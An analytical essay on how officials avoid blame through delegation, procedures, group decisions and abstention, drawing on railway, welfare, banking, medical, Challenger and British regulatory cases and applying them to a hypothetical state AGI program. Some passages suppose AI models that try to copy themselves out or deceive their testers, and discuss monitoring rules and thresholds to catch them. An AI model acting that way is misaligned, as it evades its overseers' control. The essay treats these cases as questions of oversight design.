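On May 1, 2009, a train derailed after one of its wheels broke. The Federal Railway Authority required more frequent wheel inspections, and the operator failed to carry them out as agreed. That summer it had to withdraw most of its trains. Services had partly recovered by September, when the discovery of faults in brake maintenance took most of the fleet out of service again.

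Each organization could say something true in its defense. The operator could say that its parent company had demanded higher profits, and Deutsche Bahn could reply that the subsidiary's managers had neglected the inspections. Politicians in Berlin could say that they had ordered and paid for a train service but did not maintain the wheels. Their critics could ask why they had signed a contract that gave them so little control over maintenance. The federal government owned Deutsche Bahn and had wanted to sell shares in it, so it was partly responsible for the pressure for profits, but it could still say that a company board made the decisions.

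The operator's managing directors lost their jobs in July, and Berlin withheld some of the payments due under the contract. Berlin's transport senator, the state minister responsible, kept her post. *Bank-Supervision in the EU and Blame Attribution in Germany* (Sadeh, Bitton and colleagues, 2025) cites research on the crisis by Bach and Wegrich as evidence that governments can shift blame by delegating to private agents. But S-Bahn Berlin was private only in legal form, since the federal government ultimately owned all of it. Berlin's politicians could therefore direct their anger at another government as well as a company.

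The safety supervisor had a different incentive from everyone else. People could have blamed it for a second accident if another wheel had broken on a train it had allowed to run. It insisted on inspections, which deprived passengers of weeks of service but also kept unchecked wheels off the tracks. Dividing responsibility among many organizations can disperse blame and still leave one of them with a strong reason to prevent the harm, if that organization has the power to stop the work.

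### Reorganization and staff turnover

An official can also avoid blame by changing the organization or the people in it. A successor takes over responsibility for the problem but can reasonably ask for time to study it. Critics then struggle to find anyone who made the original decision and still holds the post. The organization loses continuity, and with it much of the knowledge needed to finish a difficult job.

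Britain's Child Support Agency shows how long this can last. The agency opened in 1993 to calculate and collect payments from absent parents, and its assessments were slow and often inaccurate from the start. The Labour government that took office in 1997 promised a radical reform that depended on a new computer system. In November 2004, after several delays, the government admitted that the system did not work. The agency's chief executive resigned, and the successor needed time to write proposals. The minister responsible was replaced more than once in 2005 alone. In 2006 the government found the proposals too expensive and began another review, and it did not replace the agency until 2008.

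No minister had to resign over it. Ministers blamed the previous government, the computer company and the agency itself. Blaming the previous government became harder to believe once Labour had been in power for most of the agency's existence. The party was eventually blamed, even though individual ministers had moved on, but this happened too slowly to produce an early solution. Meanwhile, many parents and children did not get the money they were owed.

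Prime ministers reshuffle their governments to reward allies, remove rivals and replace people who have resigned over something else. We need not assume that anyone moved ministers around for this purpose, since the moves gave the same protection either way.

Staying in a job does not always increase an official's exposure to blame. Flemming Hansen was Denmark's transport minister for more than 2,100 days. Newspapers gave him the main blame in about 30 percent of negative articles on the state rail company DSB during his first 200 days, but in about 10 percent over his whole term. He may have learned to keep his distance from the company, but the dispute over Arriva's contract early in his term could also explain much of the difference.

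Turnover would be a particular problem in a state AGI program if a fault appeared long after training. One director might approve the training data, another the safety tests and a third the release. If the model then failed, the third director could say she had inherited it, and the first two could say they would never have released it. Good records would make those claims easier to check, but the program would still have lost the knowledge of the people who had left.

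### Delegation to Europe

A study of bank supervision provides evidence against agency strategies. After the European banking crisis of 2010–12, governments gave the European Union (EU) authority to supervise their largest banks. Sadeh and colleagues expected this to protect national governments when a bank failed, because voters could blame the EU. They tested this in 2024 with 1,724 adults in Germany.

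Each participant compared eleven pairs of imaginary political parties and chose one party or neither from each pair. Each party had nine features that varied at random, including whether it was in government, its views on the EU, whether national or EU authorities dominated bank supervision, and how much of a bank bailout taxpayers had to pay. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how each one affected a party's support.

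Governing parties lost between 12 and 18 percent of the public's support over a taxpayer-funded bailout. The loss was larger when the EU dominated supervision, the opposite of what Sadeh and colleagues had expected. They found that delegation did not protect the government among any group of voters, whether divided by sex, region, education or political views. Left-wing governments lost 20 to 23 percent under EU supervision, and governments hostile to the EU could lose more than half of their vote.

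A government hostile to the EU might do so badly because voters see it as incompetent or hypocritical to complain about the EU while relying on it to supervise banks, but the experiment did not test this explanation. It also measured support for parties instead of asking who was to blame, and voters can withdraw support from a party without believing it caused the failure.

Some preliminary results complicate the main one. After a taxpayer-funded bailout, participants turned against parties in general but were more lenient toward large governing parties than toward others. If they weren't singling out the government, delegation had less blame to shift. These results come from a January 2025 working draft, and the participants, recruited online, were not a representative sample of Germans.

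The results may differ from those of the street maintenance experiments because the experiments made different comparisons. In Normaltown, people compared politicians who managed the streets themselves with politicians who had handed the job to someone else. Germany already had an independent bank supervisor, so the experiment there compared one kind of delegation with another. Sadeh and colleagues chose Germany partly for this reason, because an effect found there would probably appear in other countries too. But not finding an effect in such a difficult case is weaker evidence about countries where ministers had been supervising the banks themselves.

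The same explanation fits the railways. The Danish government gave DSB more independence in 1999, but journalists already blamed DSB for most of the problems. Sadeh and colleagues conclude more generally from Mortensen's later work on DSB that governments can shift more blame to more autonomous agencies. The newspaper figures from before and after 1999 offer little support for this. Delegation may help governments avoid blame only when it changes who people think is running the service.

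The size of the failure probably also matters. A taxpayer can accept that a maintenance unit is responsible for a pothole, but after a bailout costing billions, she may expect the government to answer for it regardless of who supervised the bank. An AGI accident that killed people would be closer to the banking crisis than to a pothole, so evidence from damaged streets could overstate how much a contractor or independent board would protect the government from blame.

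### When software makes the decision

Officials can also delegate decisions to software, such as a program that chooses which benefits claims to investigate. They give up some judgment over individual cases but usually keep the power to overrule the program or stop using it. Unlike a human delegate, the program has no career to protect and can't publicly blame them, although the company that sold it might.

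*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports that most research has found that people blame AI systems more than other machines, such as vending machines, but less than they blame humans. In an extreme case, people vandalized autonomous vehicles after a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. People evidently blame the software itself, though many scholars would consider this a mistake because software cannot be a proper target of punishment.

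People who blame a program for a harm don't necessarily blame the official less. Suppose people rate a clerk's responsibility for wrongly stopping a family's benefits at 80 out of 100. If the clerk was following a program's recommendation, they might rate the program at 40 and the clerk at 50, which would mean some blame had shifted to the program. They might also rate the program at 40 and still rate the clerk at 80, because two parties can both be fully at fault. A useful experiment would keep the harm and the official the same, vary only whether the official relied on software, and measure how much people blamed the official.

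James and colleagues cite an experiment by Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), who found that people blamed a decision-maker less when she delegated an unpopular decision to someone else. But a human delegate can choose to be fair or unfair, and people may not believe that a program has that choice. If they don't, they could hold the official who delegated to the program responsible for what it does.

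*Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) connects this question to political research on blame avoidance, including Weaver's work. It describes earlier evidence that people hesitate to let algorithms make decisions that affect others. Niszczota and Kaszás (2020), for instance, found people less willing to delegate tasks to machines if the decisions would cost third parties money. An official who handed such a decision to software could attract extra blame, as English politicians may have done by hiring a private company. This is only a plausible prediction, because the evidence concerns people's reluctance to use algorithms, not blame for using them.

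Software can also make responsibility harder to trace inside an office. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021), a conceptual paper, describes three ways this can happen. Responsibility may be spread among many people, outside pressure may lead staff to accept a program's output, or staff may accept it because they don't understand it well enough to object.

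All three could affect the benefits clerk. Her employer requires her to use the program, a company designed it, and another department supplied the data. If she questions a recommendation, she has to explain the delay to her manager. She also can't tell which facts about the family produced the recommendation. When the family complains, she says she followed the procedure, and nobody else involved made a decision about that family.

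This can happen even if the program isn't especially advanced. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* points out that whether people can understand a system depends on what they already know. A clerk may not understand a formula that its designer finds obvious. The paper considers this problem especially serious in government, because officials who use the program are supposed to answer to citizens for what they do.

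In a state AGI program, officials might rely on AI systems to test other AI systems, since there could be too much output for people to check. If a dangerous model passed, the director could say that the testing system had found nothing wrong. This defense would be more convincing if she had evidence that the system usually caught such faults. Without it, critics could reasonably ask why she had trusted one poorly understood system to approve another.

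### The problem of motive

The structure of an arrangement is not enough to show why an official chose it, because every arrangement described here also has an ordinary justification. Contractors may have specialist knowledge, or lower costs because they do the same work for many clients. Denmark wanted its railway to compete on market terms. Many European banks operate across borders, and most research on EU bank supervision treats it as a response to a market failure that national governments could not solve alone.

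Sadeh and colleagues suggest that Germany's reluctance to join the EU's banking union shows its government had little interest in having an EU authority to blame. That is possible, but the government could have welcomed someone else to blame and still held back because it feared paying for failing banks in other countries.

Hood replies that a minister can have both motives. She may hire specialists because they know more than she does and also because they will share the blame if something goes wrong, and she may not know which reason mattered more. In that case, it makes more sense to ask whether the arrangement would still be worthwhile if it gave her no protection than to look for her one true motive.

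The details of an arrangement can offer some evidence of whether it is meant to avoid blame. A director who hired a company to test AGI models because it had better engineers would presumably want detailed results, including the embarrassing ones, and would keep enough expert staff to understand them. If she asked only for a certificate that the tests had been completed, blame avoidance would be a more likely motive, though she might have been short of staff.

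## Policy strategies: rules, group decisions and refusing to act

Relying on procedure is a policy strategy for avoiding blame. For example, a certificate of completion for the required tests can protect the director of a state AGI program even if the tests were poor. After an accident, she can show that she followed a procedure, and her critics may accept that.

Hood divides policy strategies into four sub-types.

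| Hood's term | What the official does | What she can say after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Protocolization | Follows a written rule | "I did what the rules required." |
| Herding | Decides as part of a group, or does what everyone else in the field does | "We all agreed." |
| Individualization | Leaves the choice, and its risk, to each person | "You knew the danger and decided for yourself." |
| Abstinence | Stops the activity or never starts it | "We don't do that." |

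### Deciding together and letting others decide

Deciding as a group protects each member because critics find it hard to single one out. Boerbaitz also lists powerful unions among Hood's examples, presumably because a worker is harder to blame when colleagues will defend her. Copying other organizations offers similar protection. John Maynard Keynes observed in 1936 that investors damage their reputations less by failing alongside everyone else than by succeeding with unusual methods.

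Groups can also prevent harm if their members actually check each other's judgment. Suppose three engineers each have a 70 percent chance of noticing a fault in a rocket, and any one of them can stop the launch. If they inspect the rocket independently, the chance that all three miss the fault is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent. If two rely on the third's inspection, the chance is 30 percent. The launch form has three signatures either way, so the engineers get the same protection from blame.

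A government can also avoid blame by leaving the choice to individuals. A town council that can't afford a lifeguard might put up a sign telling people to swim at their own risk. Fewer people drown if the sign keeps weak swimmers out of the water, but if everyone ignores it, it only shifts responsibility from the council to the swimmers.

A state AGI program could do something similar by releasing a model with a list of its known faults and letting each hospital decide whether to use it. The hospital would know its needs better than the program's director would. But it couldn't weigh faults that the model's builders hadn't found, and its patients would bear a risk that the hospital had accepted for them.

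### Rules that decide automatically

Weaver's example is automatic indexing, which the United States has used for Social Security pensions since 1975. In 2010 pensioners got no increase for the first time under the formula, because consumer prices had fallen, and no member of Congress had to vote for that result. Pensioners could still blame Congress, however, for not approving the one-off payment of $250 that President Obama proposed instead.

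The same law also shows how an automatic rule can repeat a mistake. The formula Congress passed in 1972 in effect counted inflation twice when it set new retirees' pensions, so those pensions grew faster than Congress intended until it corrected the formula in 1977. People who retired under the corrected formula found that slightly older neighbors were getting more, and some of them lobbied Congress for years.

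In a state AGI program, the risk of an automatic rule would depend on what action it triggered. A rule might shut down a training run whenever a monitoring system found that the model had tried to copy itself elsewhere. The director couldn't be pressed to ignore the warning to keep to the schedule, and a false alarm would delay the program somewhat. A rule that automatically released every model with a passing score would relieve her of the decision just as well, but if the tests had missed a problem, nobody would be responsible for stopping the release.

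Hinterleitner and Sager expect that changing a policy's design will protect officials less from blame when the policy arouses strong feelings but has little direct effect on most people's lives. A state AGI program could easily fit that description. Most voters would know it from the news, and after a serious accident they might not care how carefully someone had drafted the release rule.

### How a rule protects the person who follows it

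Suppose the neighbor with the rotten tree had checked it every spring against a list from his insurance company. The list covered dead branches and a leaning trunk but not fungus at the roots, which brought the tree down. He and the car's owner would then argue about whether he had done the checks, which his completed sheets would prove, rather than whether he should have known that the tree was dangerous.

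The list helps him with both parts of blame. He can say he took all the care expected of an ordinary owner, so he couldn't have avoided the damage. If the car's owner replies that any sensible check would include fungus, he can say the insurer wrote the list. The insurer might answer that it followed the best advice available at the time, and the adviser may have retired.

But the list also makes him easier to blame if he departs from it, because a missing sheet is much easier to prove than poor judgment. He even has a reason not to look for anything else, since if he records fungus and then does nothing, he has created evidence against himself. An official in the same position may follow a rule she can see doesn't fit the case, because she would have to defend an exception personally.

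Many rules protect people from both harm and blame. Before closing a patient, a surgical team counts its sponges to make sure none is left inside. Surgeons know this hazard well, the count detects it directly, and if the number is wrong, they know immediately that they have to look again. If hospitals keep finding sponges in patients whose counts were recorded as correct, they can change how they count.

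A procedure is less likely to prevent harm if the hazard is new, because the people who wrote it had to guess what to look for. The procedure may also be untested, so nobody knows how often it misses a fault. Managers sometimes measure only a proxy for safety, such as the number of tests their staff have completed. Staff can raise that number by choosing quick tests, which would make the records look better without making anyone safer. Critics have made a similar complaint about oversight of the US nuclear weapons laboratories.

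Any safety procedure in an early AGI program would probably have some of these weaknesses. The engineers would be looking for faults in systems unlike any built before, and they might have few accidents to learn from. That is a reason to test the procedure, by planting known faults in some models and counting how many it catches, rather than to go without one.

### Military hospitals where some patients cannot sue

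Doctors have a reason to order tests they don't expect to help the patient, because a test result is useful evidence if the patient sues. This is part of what people call defensive medicine. It is hard to measure because nearly every patient in an ordinary hospital can sue, so researchers have no comparison group.

*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compares patients in the US Military Health System, which insures members of the armed forces and their families. Whether these patients can sue for malpractice depends on who they are and where they are treated.

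| Patient | Military hospital on a base | Civilian hospital off base |
|---|---|---|
| On active duty | Cannot sue | Can sue |
| Family member or retiree | Can sue | Can sue |

Comparing active-duty patients on and off base would not be enough, because the two kinds of hospital may differ in other ways. Family members and retirees can sue in both places, so the gap between the hospitals for these patients shows how large those other differences are. The researchers could therefore subtract that gap from the one for active-duty patients.

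One of their supplementary analyses, limited to conditions that patients can't easily put off, shows how the subtraction works. Treatment was about 3.2 percent less intensive on base than off it for patients who could sue anywhere, and about 6.6 percent less intensive for active-duty patients. The difference of 3.4 percentage points is the estimated effect of immunity from lawsuits.

The armed forces also closed 15 base hospitals during the study period, which sent many active-duty patients to civilian hospitals, where they could sue. Frakes and Gruber found that the treatment of active-duty patients in the affected areas then became 3 to 4 percent more intensive relative to that of other patients.

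The data covered nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013, according to *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a research summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. Immunity from lawsuits reduced overall spending on hospital stays by about 5 percent. Diagnostic testing fell by 22 percent, so most of the defensive treatment seems to have happened during diagnosis.

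Frakes and Gruber found no evidence that preventing patients from suing worsened their outcomes, including deaths and readmissions. This is reassuring but not conclusive. Fewer than one patient in 200 died within 90 days, so a small increase would be hard to detect, and someone can suffer from a late diagnosis without dying or returning to the hospital.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Estimates for urgent conditions alone and for patients of all ages range from about 2 to 13 percent, depending on the sample and method. Military doctors are also more likely than other doctors to be salaried, so they may gain less from ordering an extra scan, and soldiers are healthier than most patients. In *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, an interview about the study, the researchers stressed that even a real effect of 5 percent has only a limited impact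 on US health spending.

The study concerns only the additional tests that doctors ordered when they could be sued. These defensive tests appear to have helped patients very little. The study doesn't measure whether they helped doctors, for example by reducing lawsuits or giving them an easier defense in court. It also doesn't show that most medical tests are useless, because patients who couldn't sue still got most of the tests.

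Doctors who were immune from lawsuits could still lose their jobs or their colleagues' respect, so the change in spending reflects the threat of lawsuits, not fear of blame in general. A government can compensate victims without restoring that threat. Congress has since created a scheme that pays some injured servicemembers, but they still can't sue, as the Congressional Research Service's *Military Medical Malpractice and the Feres Doctrine* explains.

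An extra test could be worth more in a state AGI program than in a hospital, but only if it can find the fault it is meant to catch. A test that finds nothing 999 times out of 1,000 may be a poor use of money if a missed fault means one more week in bed, but well worth the money if a missed fault could kill thousands of people.

### The Challenger launch

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died. Rubber rings called O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, and hot gas escaped through it.

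The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had advised NASA in a conference call not to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the seal temperature on the coldest earlier launch. The forecast was for a freezing night. NASA managers challenged the engineers' reasoning. Thiokol's managers left the call to discuss it among themselves and came back recommending a launch.

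A presidential commission led by William Rogers, a former secretary of state, concluded that the decision-making was seriously flawed. It found that Thiokol's managers had overridden their own engineers to accommodate a major customer, and that NASA's most senior launch officials never learned of the engineers' objection. According to Psych Safety's guide to safety research, the Commission and the press settled on an account of managerial wrongdoing, in which managers knowingly overrode the engineers because of schedule and budget pressure.

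The sociologist Diane Vaughan came to a different conclusion. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996), she argues that the managers were mostly conforming to NASA's rules and did not believe they were gambling with lives. She had started out looking for misconduct, and closely studied the three most controversial of the apparent violations the Commission had identified. In a passage that appears in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she reports that these were "actions completely in accordance with NASA rules." For example, Commission members had treated NASA's waivers as a reckless way of ignoring requirements, but the waivers were part of a formal process.

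Vaughan called what she found the "normalization of deviance." Engineers inspected the boosters after each flight and reported any damage to the seals as a possible danger. They then studied the damage and either made a repair or calculated that the seals would hold anyway. Managers formally accepted the remaining risk, and the shuttle flew again. At the next review, everyone compared the new damage with what the last review had accepted. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept returning safely.

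Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, objected to one of the arguments that made this possible. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of one third of its radius. In tests, a ring failed only when it was cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. But the designers had never intended the rings to erode. Feynman saw the erosion as a sign that something was wrong and that nobody fully understood it.

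The same thing could happen with AI models. Suppose a program's rule allows a new model to deceive its testers at most 25 percent more often than the last model that passed. If the first model deceives them in 1 percent of tests, the fifth model after it could do so in 3 percent and the tenth in 9 percent, and all of them would pass. A fixed limit of 2 percent would stop the fourth model after the first. The program's managers could still vote to raise the limit, but they would have to do so openly.

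In its review procedures, NASA also expected engineers to support their claims with numbers, and Thiokol's engineers didn't have enough data to prove that the cold was dangerous. The seals were badly damaged on the coldest flight, but they were also damaged on a warm one. The Commission later made a clearer comparison by including the flights without damage, using records that already existed on the evening of the call. All four flights with seal temperatures of 63 degrees or below had heat damage to the O-rings, compared with three of the twenty at 66 degrees or above.

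Before Vaughan's book, the most popular explanation was groupthink, according to Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*. Groupthink is the tendency of people in a close group to keep their doubts to themselves. Vaughan puts more weight on years of reviews than on that one evening, but the call still shows a weakness of group decisions. When a NASA manager asked at the end whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke. The engineers who had objected thought their managers had already decided, and people at NASA could take the silence as agreement.

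The two accounts point to different remedies. If managers knowingly overrode the engineers, NASA needed different managers and a way for engineers to reach the people above them. If the managers were following normal practice, their replacements could have made the same mistake. In 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* was lost after insulating foam struck its wing. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to accept it. Vaughan considers the two decisions similar, and the repetition supports her view. It doesn't rule out the Commission's emphasis, since NASA was also short of money and under schedule pressure before the second accident.

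All of this could be true even if no one at NASA designed the reviews to avoid blame. In any case, the reviews gave managers little protection from it. Within months of the accident, several of the managers involved in the launch decision had retired or moved to other jobs. Seven people had died on live television, and few viewers would have been satisfied to hear that the required reviews had been completed.

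### Refusing to act

An official who abstains from an activity can't make mistakes in carrying it out. She may also benefit from omission bias, people's tendency to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. For example, if a regulator approves a drug that kills ten people, their families know whom to blame, but if she delays a drug that would have saved ten others, their families may never learn that it existed.

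Doctors who fear lawsuits sometimes abstain too. *The Ecology of Defensive Medicine and Malpractice Litigation* distinguishes ordering extra tests from refusing to perform high-risk procedures, which it calls negative defensive medicine. After a refusal, the patient may go untreated or find another surgeon, who may be more or less skilled. The 5 percent difference in military hospitals wouldn't include most of the harm from these refusals, because the study compared how intensively hospitals treated the patients they had admitted.

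Abstaining can also be the right decision. In August 1986, after the *Challenger* accident, President Reagan announced that NASA would stop launching commercial satellites on the shuttle, and companies turned to rockets without crews. Those rockets sometimes exploded too, but they could put satellites in orbit without risking astronauts' lives. The decision spared NASA some future blame, but it would have been sensible anyway.

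Whether refusing to act reduces harm depends largely on who takes over the activity and whether they can do it more safely. In a state AGI program, the director might refuse to train a model that her engineers considered too dangerous. If nobody else could build it for several years, the refusal would remove the danger for that time, and the engineers could use the delay to learn how to control such a model. If a private company had the same plans and weaker security, the danger would move to a laboratory outside her control. She would avoid blame for any accident there, but the public would be in more danger than if she had trained the model herself.

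She might not know which of these situations she was in, because rivals keep their plans secret and people who want to go ahead can say that someone else will do it anyway. Her refusal could also affect what rivals do, since a company may be racing mainly because it expects the government to. An official who wanted to reduce the danger, and not just her own share of the blame, would try to get the others to stop too. She could ask Congress for a limit that applied to private laboratories, or propose an agreement with other governments. That would expose her to more blame than a quiet refusal, because she would have to argue for the limit in public and answer for it if a rival ignored it.

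## When avoiding blame also reduces harm

An official who makes her program safer also makes herself less likely to be blamed. Hood therefore argues in *Risk and Government* that only "the wrong sort of blame-avoidance" needs discouraging. This sort can be hard to recognize, because a step that protects only the official may look as good to her as one that protects the public.

### Three ways to halve the blame

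Suppose that a state AGI program has a 2 percent chance of a serious accident this year. If there is an accident, there is an 80 percent chance that people outside the program find out. If they do, there is a 70 percent chance that they attribute it to the program's director. Her expected blame, meaning the chance that she ends the year with the blame for an accident, is the product of all three:

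*2% × 80% × 70% = 1.12%*

The numbers are illustrative. The model also treats every accident as equally bad and assumes that she can change one of the chances without affecting the others, which often isn't true. Here are three things she could do.

| What the director does | Chance of an accident | Chance that outsiders find out | Chance that they attribute it to her | Expected blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
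| Nothing | 2% | 80% | 70% | 1.12% |
| Repairs half of the faults that could cause an accident | 1% | 80% | 70% | 0.56% |
| Classifies more of the program's records | 2% | 40% | 70% | 0.56% |
| Makes a contractor partly responsible for safety | 2% | 80% | 35% | 0.56% |

Only the repairs make anyone safer, as only the delay did in the earlier example. They probably also take the most work. She could classify the records in an afternoon, but her engineers might need a year to fix the faults.

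The contract also makes the repairs less valuable to her. Without the contract, repairing half of the faults would cut her expected blame by 0.56 percentage points, from 1.12 to 0.56 percent. With the contract, the same repairs would prevent just as many accidents but cut her expected blame by only 0.28 points, from 0.56 to 0.28 percent. If she also classified the records, the reduction would fall to 0.14 points.

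She may care about safety for its own sake and order the repairs anyway. The arithmetic covers only her fear of blame, which is the motive that a contract or a secrecy rule can weaken.

### Who gets the blame instead

Signing the contract gives the contractor a reason to be careful. If the contractor takes the blame that the director avoids, its expected blame is also 0.56 percent, and the repairs would save each of them 0.28 points. Together they gain as much from the repairs as the director did alone before she signed. Secrecy doesn't give anyone else a reason to be careful, because outsiders can't blame anyone for an accident they never hear about.

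Splitting the incentive can still do damage, so transferring all of the responsibility can be safer than transferring part of it. Suppose the money and time needed for the repairs would be as great a burden to whoever made them as 0.4 points of blame. The director would have made the repairs when she stood to gain 0.56 points. Now neither she nor the contractor would, unless they agreed to share the burden, because each would gain only 0.28 points. If the contract had moved all of the responsibility instead of half, the contractor would gain the full 0.56 points and make the repairs.

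This works only if the contractor has the authority to stop a training run, enough information to find faults, and the money to fix them. Hood and Rothstein, in *Business Risk Management in Government*, warn that when public bodies concentrate on limiting their own liability, the most risk can end up with the politically weakest body instead of the one with the best knowledge or resources. A weak body may be unable to refuse the responsibility or to carry it out.

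The director may also fail to shift the blame as intended, because voters have their own views on who deserves it. *The Risk Game and the Blame Game* (Hood, 2002) starts from anthropologists' observation that no risk is free of blame.

Hood cites British polls from late 2000. In one, 80 percent of people said that Railtrack, the private company in charge of the tracks, should take the blame for a crisis on the railways. In a later poll, 24 percent blamed the Labour government, while 42 percent held the previous Conservative government, which had privatized the railways, greatly to blame. Hood infers that if the Conservatives had still been in office, voters would at least have divided the blame between politicians and the company. When fuel prices rose that autumn, 63 percent blamed the British government most, while oil-producing countries were limiting production.

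If the blame came back to the director in this way, she would again have full reason to be careful, but she would have signed away some of the control she needed to prevent the accident.

### Four questions about any protective measure

The arithmetic suggests four questions to ask about any measure that would protect an official from blame.

1. Does it change the hazard? Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell (2006), in *A theory of risk colonization*, separate societal risks, which threaten people and their environment, from institutional risks, which threaten the organizations that deal with them. As Hood and Rothstein point out, the paperwork from a risk assessment can protect an organization that has done nothing about the danger.

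2. Does responsibility go with control? Whoever would answer for an accident should have the authority, money and information to prevent it.

3. Does information about failures increase? Engineers can't repair a fault they haven't heard about.

4. Can an outsider check? An official who wants protection has a reason to answer the other questions generously. She may also have chosen her own advisers. Hood describes a dilemma for politicians who hope to pass blame to experts. If they pick experts from one school of thought, the experts are more likely to agree, which makes it easier to blame them for a mistake. But experts from other schools are then more likely to dispute the advice, and the politicians may have to share the blame after all.

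A measure can be good without a yes to all four questions. Engineers who repair a dangerous fault reduce the hazard even if nobody outside the building learns about it. But if every answer is no, the measure probably protects only the official.

### Drinking water, benzene and released offenders

*Risk regulation under pressure* (Hood and Rothstein, 2001) examines how Britain handled six risks: radon gas in homes, dangerous dogs, road accidents, benzene in the air, pesticide residues in food and water, and child sex offenders released from prison. Hood and Rothstein wanted to know how organizations respond when outsiders demand more openness, since openness makes organizations easier to blame. Such demands had grown substantially only for benzene, pesticides and released offenders.

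Hood and Rothstein found that the organizations most consistently tried to limit blame and liability. They delayed, disputed the demand, prepared their explanations in advance, wrote procedures, rearranged responsibilities or gave up a service altogether, in no fixed order. They also sometimes simply complied, bent demands to suit their existing purposes, or retreated step by step as the pressure continued.

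Drinking water changed the most. A 1980 European directive limited pesticide residues to 0.1 parts per billion, which was effectively zero. At first, the industry and government mostly assumed that British water met the limit, so they saw little need for extensive tests. Research in the early 1980s showed that it often didn't, particularly in England. The government replied that most breaches were harmless, and ministers told suppliers they could follow looser, health-based limits.

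The water suppliers were public enterprises at the time, so the government could also be blamed for a breach. In 1989 the government privatized them in England and Wales and required the new companies to test for pesticides and let the public see the results. The tests revealed breaches. The companies spent around £2 billion on compliance and came to meet the pesticide limit in most cases.

The government had shifted responsibility, but to companies that ran the waterworks and could recover the full cost from customers who had no other supplier. It also no longer had a reason to keep the results quiet. The health benefit is less clear. If the government's scientific advice was right, most of the breaches had never been dangerous, and customers paid a lot to remove a small risk. Hood thinks voters still blamed politicians at least partly for problems with drinking-water safety after privatization.

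A 1995 law made local authorities responsible for assessing the air in their areas, though they had little control over benzene, a cause of cancer that comes mainly from vehicle exhausts. Two years later, the government set a benzene target of no more than 5 parts per billion, to take effect in 2004. Town councils couldn't redesign engines or fuel, and they shared control of the roads with central government. A council that missed the target could defend itself by preparing an action plan. Central government had chosen a date by which it expected cleaner vehicles to have solved most of the problem. But councils had to make plans for their own areas, and anyone could compare those plans with published measurements.

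The Sex Offenders Act of 1997 required the police to keep a register of the names and addresses of child sex offenders. This made officials easier to blame, because they could no longer say they hadn't known where an offender lived. The police, probation officers, housing officials and social workers began working together to assess offenders, using written checklists. Many of the officials Hood and Rothstein interviewed said the checklists would help defend them if an offender committed another crime.

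Deciding together also spread the blame. But these agencies had rarely shared information before, and now a housing official might learn something important from a probation officer. Hood and Rothstein conclude that the agencies were better informed as a result, even if they met mainly to avoid blame. In *Business Risk Management in Government*, they recommend similar meetings for other risks that several organizations share, provided that people think about the case instead of ticking boxes. They point out that the safety analysis for Chernobyl hadn't considered that engineers might deliberately switch off the safety systems.

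Fear of blame also caused problems. Cautious police and probation officers classed many offenders as high risk, which made more work for the authorities that had to house them. A few councils protected themselves by refusing to house such men at all, although the men still had to live somewhere.

| Question | Drinking water after 1989 | Benzene after 1995 | Released offenders after 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
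| Did the hazard change? | Residues fell, with an uncertain benefit to health | Probably more because of cleaner vehicles than because of councils | Perhaps, through better supervision |
| Did responsibility go with control? | Yes | Only in part | Largely, where the agencies worked together |
| Did information about the risk increase? | Yes, for everyone | Yes, for everyone | Yes, but mainly for officials |
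| Could an outsider check? | Yes | Yes, for pollution levels | Hardly |

The last column shows why openness can't be the only goal. Officials feared that if they published the register, vigilantes would attack offenders and drive them into hiding, where nobody could supervise them. Keeping the register from the public may have been safer, though it also protected officials from scrutiny.

Hood and Rothstein call their conclusions tentative because they had few cases. They also studied how organizations responded, not how many people fell ill or suffered abuse, so the table's answers about the hazard are its least certain.

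### When openness rules backfire

Hood (2007) argues in *What happens when transparency meets blame-avoidance?* that rules requiring officials to disclose more can have no effect, unwanted side effects, or the reverse of the intended effect once officials start to protect themselves.

In 1999 the British government decided to name the retailers and suppliers whose food it had tested for pesticides. The policy had almost no effect on the companies it was meant to embarrass. The government gave them at least eight weeks' warning and published the results only once a year, so a company could say it had fixed the problem long ago. The policy also led supermarkets to question how the government took its samples, which was inconvenient for officials but may have led to better tests.

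Hood and Rothstein cite a more harmful case, in which US welfare agencies encouraged their clients to stay dependent because it improved the agencies' performance ratings. A rule backfires when it leaves people knowing less. *The reputational basis of public accountability* (Busuioc and Lodge, 2015) draws on research in which organizations under scrutiny deleted or delayed incident data and massaged hospital statistics. An official who wants to be open may also meet resistance from insurers, which Hood notes often discourage public authorities from releasing anything that looks like an admission of fault.

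The AGI director might resist an openness rule even if it reduced accidents, because it could still raise her expected blame. Suppose the rule made every accident public, raising the chance that outsiders found out from 80 to 100 percent, and outside engineers studied the reports and helped her prevent some accidents. Her expected blame would fall only if the chance of an accident fell by more than a fifth. If it fell by 15 percent, from 2 to 1.7 percent, everyone would be safer, but her expected blame would rise from 1.12 to 1.19 percent.

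Busuioc and Lodge cite regulators who disclosed more than they had to, and argue that organizations give or withhold information partly to protect their reputation for competence. But they observe that inquiries after a crisis often focus more on finding culprits than on learning, and people who expect that have good reason to say little.

Hood suggests that where these problems are serious, governments may need an alternative to "bureaucratic" transparency. One option is to make disclosure safer for the people who have the information. If the openness rule also promised the director more lenient treatment for accidents she reported, and this cut the chance that people held her responsible from 70 to 50 percent, her expected blame would be 0.85 percent, and she would be better off than without the rule.

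### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

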